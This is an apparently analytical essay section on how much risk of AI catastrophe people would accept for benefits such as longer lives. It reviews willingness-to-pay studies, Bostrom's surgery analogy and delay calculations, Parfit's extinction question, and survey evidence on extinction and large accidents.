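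The patient's complaint shows that the baseline also determines how to value the benefits. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used WTA for chatbots because users already had them. If the starting point is the present world, the benefits of future AI are gains, measured by WTP, and the added risk is a loss, measured by WTA. If the starting point is rapid development, a pause would take away the benefits and remove the risk, so WTA measures the benefits and WTP measures the risk. If losses counted ten times as much as gains in both cases, changing the baseline would alter the ratio of benefits to risks a hundredfold. That is an extreme case, but it shows how greatly a researcher's choice of baseline could change the answer.

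Hammitt (2015), in *Implications of the WTP–WTA Disparity for Benefit–Cost Analysis*, argues that this debate about measurement can hide the more basic question of whether the benefits to some people justify the harm to others, and that it is more useful to ask this openly. Economists often judge a policy by whether the winners could compensate the losers, or whether the losers could pay the winners to drop it. Suppose AI would impose a 10% risk of death on one person, who has a gamma of 2, and would benefit an investor. The person at risk would require 125% of their consumption to accept the risk, but could offer only 33% to prevent it. If the investor would gain an amount equal to 80% of that person's consumption, the investor couldn't afford to compensate the person at risk, who couldn't afford to pay the investor to stop. Whether the project goes ahead would then depend entirely on which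 of them has the right to decide.

He argues that when the same person receives the benefits and bears the risk, their preference can't depend on which measure the analyst picks. Suppose AI would double the consumption of the person with a gamma of 2, at a 10% risk of death. Going ahead is worth 0.9 × 5.5, or 4.95, which is less than the 5 they have now. So they should refuse the package if they don't have it and give it up if they do.

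Real respondents might not be so consistent, since they could prefer whichever option the survey described as their starting point. Researchers could test this by telling half the sample that AI development will continue unless people vote to stop it, and the other half that it will stop unless people vote to continue. If the two groups accepted very different risks, neither group's answer could serve as the public's threshold.

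Willingness to accept (WTA) seems the better measure for deciding whether to add a risk in exchange for benefits, because the people who would bear the risk don't yet face it or have the benefits. Willingness to pay (WTP) is better for deciding how much to spend on safety once development is going ahead.

### What present people would pay to prevent a catastrophe

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments should set their spending on prevention according to what people alive today would pay for it. They want to show that people don't need to care about distant generations to support spending much more. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using published estimates of the danger from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the average American's chance of dying in such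 a catastrophe over the next decade at about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They then consider a package of measures that would cost the US less than $400 billion over the decade. Most of the money would go to protection against pandemics, and at most about $10 billion to AI safety and governance. They assume that the package would cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points:

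```
Fall in each American's risk of death:    0.1% × 5/9 ≈ 0.055%
Expected American lives saved:            0.055% × 330 million ≈ 181,500
Value at a VSL of $7 million:             $1.27 trillion
Value discounted at 7% for ten years:     $646 billion
```

That comes to about $2,000 of benefit for each American, at a cost of about $1,200. Even counting only Americans alive today, the benefit is about $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley chose cautious figures throughout. They think a fall of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that fall and more typical values for the VSL and the discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

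The estimated fall in risk is the weakest part of the calculation, because it rests on the two philosophers' judgment about measures that nobody has tried on this scale. Under their other cautious assumptions, the package would have to cut the risk by at least about 0.06 percentage points to pay for itself. The choice between WTP and WTA matters less. For such a small change in each person's risk, the two should in theory be almost equal, and if people did demand more for bearing the risk than they would pay to avoid it, using WTA would only strengthen the case for spending.

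Shulman and Thornley contrast this approach with a policy that treats the loss of all future generations as an overwhelming moral disaster, which would justify enormous sacrifices for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction. A government might have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, or regulate new technology so cautiously that people alive today missed out on cures. They argue that voters would stop supporting a government that tried this. A policy based on WTP avoids losing their support because it rarely makes people pay much more than the safety is worth to them, and Shulman and Thornley think it would reduce the risk of extinction by almost as much.

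In their view, people who care more about the distant future can still try to persuade others, and if the public then becomes willing to pay for something like a refuge that would help civilisation recover, the government should fund it.

Their claim that voters would accept the spending is a prediction, because the VSL comes mostly from choices about dangerous jobs rather than questions about catastrophe. A contingent valuation survey could test it by asking Americans whether they would vote for the package if it cost them $1,200 each.

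## How much AI risk would people take for a lower risk of dying from disease?

Questions about money make it harder to find out what risk people would accept, because income limits what they can pay and some refuse on principle to sell their safety. In a risk-risk trade-off, respondents instead choose between two dangers, such as dying in a car crash and getting a lung disease. For AI, they could weigh a chance of catastrophe against their ordinary risk of dying from disease, which AI might lower through better medicine.

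### Finding the exchange rate between two dangers

Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1991), in *Pricing Environmental Health Risks*, used this method to find out how bad people consider severe chronic bronchitis compared with death in a car accident. They questioned 389 shoppers at a mall in Greensboro, North Carolina. Few people know what the disease involves, so a computer program first described 13 consequences, such as lifelong shortness of breath, periodic stays in hospital and having to wear an oxygen tank. The shoppers then chose between two places to live, both supposedly safer than their present home:

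| | Bronchitis cases per 100,000 people a year | Car deaths per 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|---|
| Area A | 75 | 15 |
| Area B | 55 | 19 |

If a shopper preferred Area B, the program raised its bronchitis risk step by step until the shopper found the two areas equally good. If the shopper preferred Area A, the program lowered the number of car deaths in Area B. Suppose someone found the areas equally good when Area B had 65 cases of bronchitis and 19 deaths. For this person, having ten fewer cases than Area A makes up for having four more deaths, so a case of bronchitis is 40% as bad as a death.

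The median shopper rated bronchitis 0.32 times as bad as death. The mean was 0.68, because about a fifth of the shoppers rated bronchitis worse than death, some of them four times worse. The disease was severe, so they may have meant it. But Viscusi and colleagues also suggest that people are too optimistic about dangers they can influence, so some shoppers may have assumed that their own risk of a fatal crash was lower than the stated risk.

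Some shoppers found the task hard. When one place was safer in both respects, about a fifth of them chose the other on their first attempt, though nearly all of these answered correctly after an explanation. Viscusi and colleagues excluded 102 of the 389 shoppers from the exchange rate calculation because their answers were too inconsistent or extreme to give a rate. Fifty-three of those excluded had kept choosing the same place until the other was safer on one risk and no worse on the other. Someone who refuses any risk of catastrophe would answer an AI survey the same way, so a researcher who copied this rule would exclude the most cautious respondents.

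### Gambles and chains

In a standard gamble, the respondent imagines having an illness and being offered an operation that will either cure or kill them. The researcher raises the risk of death until the respondent no longer wants the operation. *Risk-risk versus standard gamble procedures for measuring health state utilities* (Dolan, Jones-Lee and Loomes) tested this method and risk-risk trade-offs as alternatives to contingent valuation, whose validity economists had come to doubt.

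In theory, the two methods measure the same thing. If bronchitis is 0.32 times as bad as death, living with it is as good as a gamble with a 32% chance of death and a 68% chance of full health. The median shopper in Greensboro should therefore accept up to a 32% risk of dying for a cure. It is less clear that they would, because the shoppers compared risks that differed by a few cases per 100,000, and Viscusi and colleagues warn that large changes in risk could give different results.

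In *On the Contingent Valuation of Safety and the Safety of Contingent Valuation*, Carthy, Chilton and colleagues (1998) studied how much people would pay for a lower risk of dying on the road. Because this is difficult to answer directly, they asked how much people would pay to cure an injury, and used a standard gamble to find what risk of death people would accept for the same cure. For example, someone might pay $10,000 for an immediate cure for a badly broken leg, or accept a 0.2% risk of death for it. Avoiding a 0.2% risk of death is then worth $10,000 to them, which implies a value of a statistical life of $5 million.

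Researchers could split the AI question in a similar way. They would first ask what risk of dying respondents would accept, with no one else at risk, for a treatment that gave them 20 more years of life. They would then ask how much private risk is as bad as one percentage point of risk that everyone dies. Someone who accepted a 10% private risk, and considered the shared risk five times as bad, would have an acceptance threshold of 2%. The drawback is that errors multiply, so if each answer could be off by a factor of two, the threshold could be off by a factor of four.

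In 2009, Viscusi asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to compare deaths from two public dangers, terrorism and natural disasters, with deaths in traffic. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *Study by W. Kip Viscusi looks at values assigned to fatalities*, they valued preventing a terrorism death about as highly as preventing a traffic death, even though traffic was the greater danger to them personally, and almost twice as highly as preventing a death from a natural disaster. So people don't always give more weight to deaths from a danger they can't control.

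Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues (2010), in *Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks*, thought that dread, ambiguity and lack of control might double the value of avoiding a death from terrorism, compared with the workplace deaths that many official estimates are based on. If people weighed the risk of an AI catastrophe only twice as heavily as a private risk, someone who accepted a 10% private risk would accept about 5% from AI. But most of the population survives a terrorist attack or a flood, so people might well weigh extinction much more heavily than that.

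### Counting years of life

A useful benchmark is the risk that someone would accept if they cared only about how many years they live. Suppose they have 40 years left, and AI would give them 20 more if it didn't kill them:

```
Without AI:    40 years
With AI:       (1 − p) × 60 years
Threshold:     p* = 1 − 40/60 = 33%
```

The extra years come at the end, so an impatient person gives them less weight. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 40 years of life have a present value of 23.3 years and 60 have a present value of 27.8, which gives a threshold of about 16%. Jones's model gave about 9% for 20 extra years, largely because it starts from a life expectancy of 100 years rather than 40.

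People may also value extra years less when they already have many. Bostrom points out that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die immediately, even though the gamble wouldn't change their life expectancy. He uses the same kind of utility function as Jones, but applies it to years of life and sets gamma to 0.26, which he describes as typical of health economics estimates. This lowers the threshold from 33% to 26%, or from 16% to 12% with discounting.

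These thresholds are all far above the 1% risk that half of the Australians in the SARA survey refused to take for 20 extra years and a stable climate. Changing gamma alone would bring the 33% down to 1% only if doubling someone's remaining life made it less than 2% better. Someone who doubted that the extra years would arrive might also refuse a 1% risk, but only if they put the chance of getting them below about 2%, or 5% with discounting. Some respondents may have been that sceptical, but it seems unlikely that half of them were.

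### Bostrom's case for risky surgery

Bostrom applies the same reasoning to a much larger benefit. The patient in his surgery comparison has severe heart disease. A bypass might kill the patient at once, but without it they will probably die within months.

Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He also assumes that if superintelligence goes well, everyone's risk of death stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, so people live another 1,400 years on average. Building superintelligence then raises average life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction is below 97%. If the gain is only 20 years, the limit is the same 33% as above, or 67% if life also becomes twice as good.

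A patient may do better by waiting for a more skilful surgeon, and humanity may do better by waiting for safer AI. Bostrom therefore also calculates how long to wait when safety research cuts the risk by a fixed percentage of its current level each year. Without discounting, he gets these delays:

| Risk of extinction if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
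|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year would lower it by about two percentage points. But about 2.5% of people would die of ordinary causes in that year, and they would have had an 80% chance of benefiting from superintelligence, so waiting would also lower the average person's chance of benefiting by about two percentage points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel out, which is why the best delay is only eight months. If the risk starts at 5%, waiting a year would lower it by only half a percentage point, which isn't enough to justify the delay.

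Discounting makes waiting more attractive because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the best delay for the 20% risk rises from eight months to 2.6 years. If the risk is 50% and research can't reduce it, the best choice changes from launching now to never launching.

Bostrom also expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the finished system. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to develop superintelligence quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully.

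On his assumptions, the ten-year delay that 80% of Australians supported would be a bad choice. Launching at a 5% risk gives people an average of 1,330 more years of life. Waiting ten years for the risk to fall to 0.5% gives them about 1,090, because 22% of them would die during the wait. Even if AI raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, waiting would give them 55 years rather than 57.

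*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a few percent risk of catastrophe could easily be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. They have less reason to wait for safer AI because they may die before it arrives, while humanity can outlive any of its members.

### The patient's own wishes

Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and people's actual preferences. He thinks the average person would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for the chance to live to 1,000, and would find the suggestion crazy. Nobody seems to have tested this. But perhaps half of the Australians accepted a 1% risk for a much smaller benefit, so he may underestimate how many people would consider the offer.

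Häggström also criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. A surgeon can't operate without consent just because surgery would raise the patient's life expectancy, and Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He concedes that requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban. In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, Jan Kulveit similarly wrote that the analysis lets a social planner decide the timing of the surgery and ignores the patient's preferences. People may want their children to be happy, want the world to continue, or want to live in a world they understand, and a count of life-years includes none of these wishes.

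Bostrom replied that the patient would presumably make the final decision, but that someone can still work out the trade-offs to inform it. He says that counting only existing people may be one part of a more plausible view, and doesn't claim that it is the right view overall. He also writes that the timing that best serves a person's own interests may differ from the timing they say they want, because they might care about a grandchild, disagree about how dangerous AI is, misjudge their own interests or give an answer that sounds respectable.

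This answer is reasonable, but it greatly limits the use of Bostrom's 97% for measuring risk tolerance. The 97% is the risk people would accept if they cared only about the length of their own lives. Like the 33%, it is a benchmark rather than a prediction of what they would accept. If they would accept far less, the difference shows how much their other concerns, beliefs and mistakes matter.

Another commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Most of us are glad they didn't, so this is a strong objection to using the model for policy. It is a weaker objection to the model's account of self-interest, because a medieval peasant who cared only about living longer might have taken a gamble that was terrible for us.

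Another criticism is that some AI catastrophes could be worse than death, such as a future in which a powerful few use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If someone considered the average catastrophe twice as bad as losing their remaining 40 years, their threshold for 20 extra years would fall from 33% to 20%.

Other critics questioned whether AI is the only cure. One proposed cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity research would justify waiting longer for AI, though he thinks few people would choose to be frozen. In a survey, respondents who expect medicine to improve without AI would see less benefit in AI and should accept less risk.

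### Why catastrophe is unlike an operation

Unlike a risky operation, a risk that AI kills everyone also puts a person's children in danger. The children would also get the extra years if AI went well, but many parents probably think it's worse to risk a child's life than to miss a chance of extending it.

Disease is also more familiar than AI catastrophe. Most people have relatives who died of cancer or heart disease, and many see such deaths as a normal part of life rather than a danger that someone could remove. They may also expect to avoid these diseases by eating well and exercising, just as drivers expect to avoid crashes. If so, they will give too little weight to a cure compared with a new danger from AI.

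The benefits may also take much longer to arrive than the danger. A successful bypass helps the patient within weeks, but a new drug needs clinical trials, which is why Bostrom himself doubts that AI systems short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly. If survey respondents read only that AI "will extend lives by 20 years", they may wonder whether they will still be alive when it does.

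### Do old and ill people accept more?

People with little time left have less to lose, so they should accept more risk for the same 20 extra years:

| Years left without AI | Threshold, no discounting | Threshold, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 25% | 8% |
| 40 | 33% | 16% |
| 20 | 50% | 35% |
| 10 | 67% | 56% |
| 2 | 91% | 88% |

Bostrom draws the same conclusion, and adds that people who are poor or miserable should also want superintelligence sooner.

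A delay before the treatment arrives could reverse the pattern. Suppose any catastrophe would come soon, but the treatment would take 25 years. If each person's yearly risk of death is constant, someone with an average of ten years left has an 8% chance of living to see the treatment, compared with 54% for someone with 40 years left. Without discounting, their thresholds would be 14% and 21%, so the younger person should accept more risk. If survey respondents aren't told when the treatment would arrive, either the old or the young could therefore report higher thresholds, depending on what they assume.

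Nobody seems to have published data on how much AI risk people would accept by age or health, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Viscusi and colleagues found that age made no significant difference to the exchange rate between bronchitis and death. However, their participants averaged only about 33 years old, and the older ones were less likely to give consistent answers. In the 2023 American poll on pausing AI, the oldest respondents were the most supportive of a pause, the opposite of what self-interest would suggest in Bostrom's model. But the poll question didn't mention curing disease, and young people have since become the more worried group.

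The best evidence on very old people comes from a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues, which Bostrom cites. They asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year of life they would give up to spend the rest in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month. When asked again a year later, the survivors would give up even less.

Someone who would give up at most one month in twelve for excellent health considers life in their present health at least 11/12 as good. They should accept at most about an 8% risk of death for a cure that added no years. So illness may shorten these patients' lives, but it doesn't seem to make most of them value their remaining time much less. Their answers are also evidence against the view that extra years are worth little after a certain age, though some healthy 40-year-olds may hold that view about their own future.

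### A survey that could separate the reasons

To find out which of these differences matter, researchers could randomly assign respondents to one of five offers, each of which changes one feature of the offer above it:

| Offer | Who could die | When the 20 extra years become available |
|---|---|---|
| Private operation | The respondent only | Now |
| Operation for everyone | Each person separately, at the same risk | Now |
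| Shared treatment | Everyone together, or nobody | Now |
| AI | Everyone together, or nobody | Now |
| AI with a delay | Everyone together, or nobody | In 25 years |

The program would raise or lower the risk of death after each answer, as in Greensboro, until the respondent was indifferent. Suppose the median thresholds, from the top of the table to the bottom, were 15%, 12%, 1%, 0.8% and 0.5%. People would then mainly object to everyone dying together, and AI itself would hardly matter. If the big drop instead came between the shared treatment and AI, something about AI would have to explain it, such as distrust of the companies that build it.

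The survey should recruit extra people who are over 75 or seriously ill, because an ordinary sample contains too few of them. It should also ask how many years respondents expect to live, whether they want 20 more, and whether they have children or grandchildren. Researchers could then compare each person's threshold with that person's life-years benchmark. If older people accepted more risk than younger people for the private operation but not for the shared treatment, concern for their families would be a likely reason.

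Researchers should ask patients these questions directly. In the study by Tsevat and colleagues, the people who made decisions for patients consistently underestimated how unwilling the patients were to give up time.

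## Do people think extinction is worse than the deaths it would cause?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He asked whether the step from peace to 99% is worse than the step from 99% to 100%. Parfit expected most people to say the first step is worse. He thought the second was worse, even though, in a population of eight billion, it adds 80 million deaths and the first adds 7.92 billion. Anyone who agrees with him must think that extinction destroys something besides the people alive at the time, such as the lives of all later generations.

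If people think extinction is no worse than eight billion deaths, researchers can estimate their tolerance for it from their tolerance for individual risks. A 1% chance of extinction would be like eight billion people each running a 1% risk of death, and researchers could learn most of what they need from a survey about surgery that puts only the patient at risk. If people think extinction is worse than that, researchers also have to measure how much worse, and people's choices of jobs and cars don't reveal this.

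Suppose again that everyone has 40 years left and AI would give them 20 more. Let L be the value of whatever else extinction destroys, as a multiple of the value of those 40 years for everyone. If L is 1, the lost future is as bad as all the deaths together. The acceptance threshold is then:

```
p* = 20 / (60 + 40 × L)
```

| L | Acceptance threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 (only the deaths matter) | 33% |
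| 0.6 | 24% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 10 | 4.3% |
| 50 | 1% |

This assumes that AI would not benefit later generations. If AI also made the future 50% better, the threshold would be 33% for any value of L, because the possible gain would grow in proportion to the possible loss.

### How many people find extinction uniquely bad?

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested Parfit's prediction on 1,251 people in the UK, 855 in the US and 196 students at the University of Oxford. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and 100%. The study counted people who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

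Schubert and colleagues used a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, instead of Parfit's 99%, to make it more plausible that humanity could recover, but this also makes it easier to agree with Parfit. Going from no deaths to 80% adds 6.4 billion deaths, while going from 80% to 100% adds 1.6 billion. Someone who weighs all deaths equally will therefore find extinction uniquely bad if L is above 0.6. With 99%, L would have to be above 0.98.

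Each participant saw one version of the question. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order:

| Version | UK public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% | Not asked |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
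| Very good future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% | 77% |

So Parfit was right about what most people think. The standard figures for the share who found extinction uniquely bad may be slightly too high, because they leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes differently. A third of the students did so. If none of the people left out found extinction uniquely bad, the shares fall to 19% in the UK, 16% in the US and 24% among the students.

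The researchers suspected that people focus on the deaths because they sympathize with the victims. If so, extinction should stand out more when the victims are zebras, since people presumably feel less for individual zebras, or when a catastrophe kills nobody and only leaves people unable to have children. More participants did find extinction uniquely bad in these versions, although the rise for sterility in the US could be due to chance (p = 0.059).

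The reminder was that humanity could still have a long future after a catastrophe that killed many people, but not after extinction. It roughly doubled the share of participants who thought the step from 80% of people dying to extinction was worse than the step from no catastrophe to 80% dying. This suggests that many people hadn't thought about the future, though the reminder may also have led participants towards the answer the researchers had in mind. Even with the reminder, half of the British participants and 61% of the Americans thought the step from no catastrophe to 80% dying was at least as bad.

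In the version with a very good future, where survivors eventually live for a very long time without war, crime or depression, most people agreed with Parfit. Few participants, then, can object in principle to counting the loss of the future. They may just not expect the future to be that good. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, the average participant expected the future to be about as good as the present, and those who expected a better future tended to think extinction was worse (a correlation of 0.51).

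This result is hard to apply to AI. Participants read that the good future would arrive unless everyone died, but in a survey about AI, that future might itself be the benefit of developing AI. Respondents who believed in it would have more to lose from extinction and also more to gain from developing AI, so they could accept either more or less risk.

Schubert and colleagues also put the question to 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Without prompting, 86% of them found extinction uniquely bad. The effective altruists in the informal poll, whose median threshold was 1%, may well have thought the same, which would help explain their answer.

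It explains much less about the Australians, half of whom also refused a 1% risk. If they resemble the British and American participants, about 20% of them would find extinction uniquely bad without a reminder, so at least 30% of the Australians must have refused for some other reason. The true figure is probably higher, because an L just above 0.6 is far too low to justify refusing a 1% risk. That takes an L of about 50 in the table above, or about 8 in Jones's model, where the threshold is lower to begin with.

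Parfit's question shows only whether a person's L is above or below a certain value. To measure L, a researcher could ask people what chance of extinction would be as bad as a 10% chance of a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths should answer 8%. Someone who answered 0.8% would consider extinction ten times as bad as the deaths alone, so their L would be 9.

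### Is extinction bad enough to be the top priority?

People who think extinction is far worse than the deaths it would cause should find even a small chance of it urgent. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of Americans and Chinese people, conducted between July 2022 and March 2024. In two American samples, 69% and 66% said that extinction within the next 100 years would be bad, as did 70% of the Chinese participants. Most of the others called it neither good nor bad, and 7% to 9% called it good.

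When American participants rated a list of reasons why extinction would be bad, they gave the most weight to the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of the people dying. The first two go beyond the deaths, so people care about such losses when someone brings them up.

Participants also estimated the probability of extinction and said how high it would have to be for prevention to become the very highest priority of governments and society. These are the median answers:

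| | US (185 people) | China (143 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability of extinction this century | 5% | 15% |
| Probability that would make it the top priority | 30% | 40% |

For 71% of the American and 64% of the Chinese participants, the required probability was higher than their own estimate. Their answers, taken literally, mean they didn't think extinction was likely enough to be the top priority.

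But 63% of the same Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority, so at least 34% of the sample gave contradictory answers. People can agree with a statement like this without weighing it against other priorities. When another American sample had to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

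A required probability of 30% is hard to reconcile with a large L. A 30% chance of eight billion deaths is 2.4 billion expected deaths, or 24 million a year over a century. Someone who would put preventing extinction ahead of healthcare only at that level doesn't seem to be adding much for the loss of the future. However, they may doubt that governments could do much to lower the risk. In the July 2022 survey, 92% of Americans thought humanity could lower it at least slightly, but Coleman and colleagues didn't ask by how much. Someone who thinks that even a vast programme would barely change the odds has good reason to prefer spending on healthcare, however bad they think extinction is.

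### Two attempts to change people's minds

Coleman and colleagues then tried to make the scale of extinction more vivid. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, one group first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and said how likely that risk would have to be to become the top priority. They then answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in the world. Their median answer was 9.5%, compared with 20% in the group that hadn't thought about the city.

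The comparison with a city halved the answer, although the world has 8,000 times as many people. Even a 9.5% risk of extinction means 760 million expected deaths, 760 times as many as the certain destruction of the city would cause.

Both groups then said how they would divide limited resources between preventing extinction and five other issues, such as healthcare and education. The scale ran from −3 (strongly prefer the other issue) to +3 (strongly prefer preventing extinction). The group that had considered the city averaged 0.64 and the other group 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance. Considering the city lowered the probability people said they required, but it did not clearly change how they would divide resources.

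In another experiment, with 568 Americans, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning about expected value, which means multiplying how bad an outcome is by how likely it is. One example was a volcano that probably wouldn't erupt but could kill thousands of people if it did, so preparing for it was worth the cost. Participants then tried three practice problems (85% solved at least two), and the researchers told them to use the method in the rest of the survey.

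The training had almost no effect on the required probability, whose median was 20% with training and 22% without. It didn't change priorities either. But it lowered the median estimate of the probability of extinction from 12% to 5%, perhaps because it made people take more care over their figures. As a result, the share of people whose required probability was above their estimate rose from 61% to 77%, although the researchers had expected it to fall.

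Coleman and colleagues' own data give some reason to doubt their suggestion that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. On the same scale from −3 to +3, people without training averaged −0.68, while the people who hadn't considered the city had averaged +0.54 two months earlier. Both groups were Americans recruited through the same website. But the questions just before the scale differed, and the people in the city experiment had first imagined a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it happened. Small differences like these may have moved the answers much further than either experiment did.

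### Why the 30% is not an acceptance threshold

The American median of 30% is the chance of extinction at which respondents would make preventing it the top priority, so it does not mean that Americans would accept a 30% chance of extinction in exchange for AI or anything else.

A family might not make fire safety its biggest expense unless the house had a 30% chance of burning down. But the same family would refuse to let a neighbour store petrol in the basement for a small rent if that added a 1% chance of fire. These percentages differ because the family's spending depends on its other needs and how much safety money can buy, while its answer to the neighbour depends on what it gets in return for a new danger.

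The two thresholds can also differ in the other direction, because people who want a lot of spending on safety may still accept a high risk. Researchers therefore can't convert the 30% into a tolerance for AI risk, even roughly.

The median American in the July 2022 sample also thought that 11% of the world's income should go to reducing the risk of extinction, and guessed that 2% already did. These figures don't measure the risk people would accept either.

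### One large accident or many small ones

Asking about accidents is another way to find out whether people think a large disaster is worse than the same number of separate deaths. Is one crash that kills 100 people worse than 100 crashes that kill one person each? Safety regulators have often assumed that it is, and some give extra weight to large accidents. Analysts express this with an exponent, α, so that the harm to society from an accident with N deaths is proportional to N to the power of α. If α is 1, only the total number of deaths matters. If α is 2, an accident that kills ten people is as bad as 100 separate deaths.

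Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, argued that no function of the number of deaths can measure a fatal accident's impact on society. One reason is that people treat accidents as signals of future trouble. A minor leak at a nuclear plant can cause more alarm than a bus crash with 20 deaths, because it suggests that other plants are less safe than people thought. Extinction can't be such a signal, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

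*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) describes a survey in which Slovic and his colleagues asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the accidents that kill one person.

London Underground commissioned research on the same question after a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people in 1987. *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety* (Jones-Lee and Loomes, 1995) concluded that people wanted to spend more per life saved on the Underground than on the roads because of concerns such as control and responsibility, and that the possibility of a large accident did not increase the amount they wanted to spend.

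Jones-Lee and Spackman (2013) report in *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* that 222 passengers were surveyed in early 1994. Only 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single Underground accident are worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 67% disagreed. When they had to choose between preventing 25 to 30 deaths in large accidents and as many in small ones, 23% chose the large accidents, 46% the small ones, and 31% thought the two equally good.

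On average, the passengers valued preventing a death in a large accident 0.98 times as highly as preventing one in a small accident. The researchers later adopted a different way of averaging, because a plain average of ratios is misleading. If half of a group values one kind of safety twice as highly as another and the other half does the reverse, the group is evenly split, yet the average ratio is 1.25 whichever kind is compared to the other. The new method gave a ratio of 0.79 for the passengers.

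However, some passengers doubted that money could prevent large accidents, since each has its own unpredictable cause. They may have chosen to prevent the small accidents because they expected better results from it, not because they thought 30 people dying together was less bad. The same doubt could make people rank preventing extinction below healthcare.

In *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, Rheinberger (2010) gave participants two tasks involving between one and 100 possible deaths. Neither lay people nor hazard experts gave extra weight to large accidents. For road accidents, the estimated badness rose with the number of deaths to the power of 0.84, which makes an accident that kills ten people about as bad as seven that kill one each. Some participants said afterwards that they would hold the authorities responsible for a series of small accidents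 but would attribute a rare large one to chance.

Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results of this kind. Thirteen point towards accepting large accidents rather than avoiding them, three point the other way, and three are mixed. One exception, a study by Itaoka and colleagues (2006), included nuclear accidents with thousands of deaths. Participants paid attention to how many people an accident would kill, not to how likely it was. People dread an AI catastrophe and have little control over it, which makes it more like a nuclear accident than a road accident. This exception may therefore be a better guide than some of the other results.

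Most of the studies also involve fewer than 1,000 deaths. At an exponent of 0.84, the death of eight billion people would be only as bad as about 210 million separate deaths. That figure is not credible, because it extrapolates from a few road deaths to all of humanity.

The exponent still helps to interpret Parfit's question. If someone found extinction uniquely bad only because deaths count for more when more people die together, their α would have to be above 3.1. An accident that killed 100 people would then be as bad as 1.6 million separate deaths, which hardly anyone believes. People who find extinction uniquely bad must therefore be thinking of something that is lost only when everyone dies.

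### Can people grow numb to deaths and still dread extinction?

Rheinberger and Treich describe how the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared three environmental risks. One will certainly kill 200 people, one has a 50% chance of killing 400, and one has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million. Each has an expected death toll of 200. Sunstein argued that governments should deal with the threat to 200 million first, because losing about two-thirds of the US population is much more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. But he worried that in practice they might deal with it last.

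One reason it might come last is psychophysical numbing, in which each further death seems to add less to how bad people feel a disaster is. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues (1997) found that people were largely insensitive to how many lives a programme would save when the number at risk was very large. If people respond to catastrophes in the same way, one that kills billions will feel hardly worse than one that kills millions.

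A person can be numb to the difference between one billion deaths and six billion and still see the end of humanity as a separate loss. Numbing conflicts with Sunstein's argument only if badness has to rise along one smooth curve, which can't get steeper and flatter at once. Numbing would also hardly affect the person's answer to Parfit's question. With an exponent of 0.84, they would find extinction uniquely bad if L was above 0.66 rather than 0.6.

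Numbing also doesn't necessarily make people more tolerant of AI risk. Someone who can't feel the difference between a million deaths and a billion probably can't feel the difference between curing a million people and curing a billion, so they would underrate the benefits as well as the danger.

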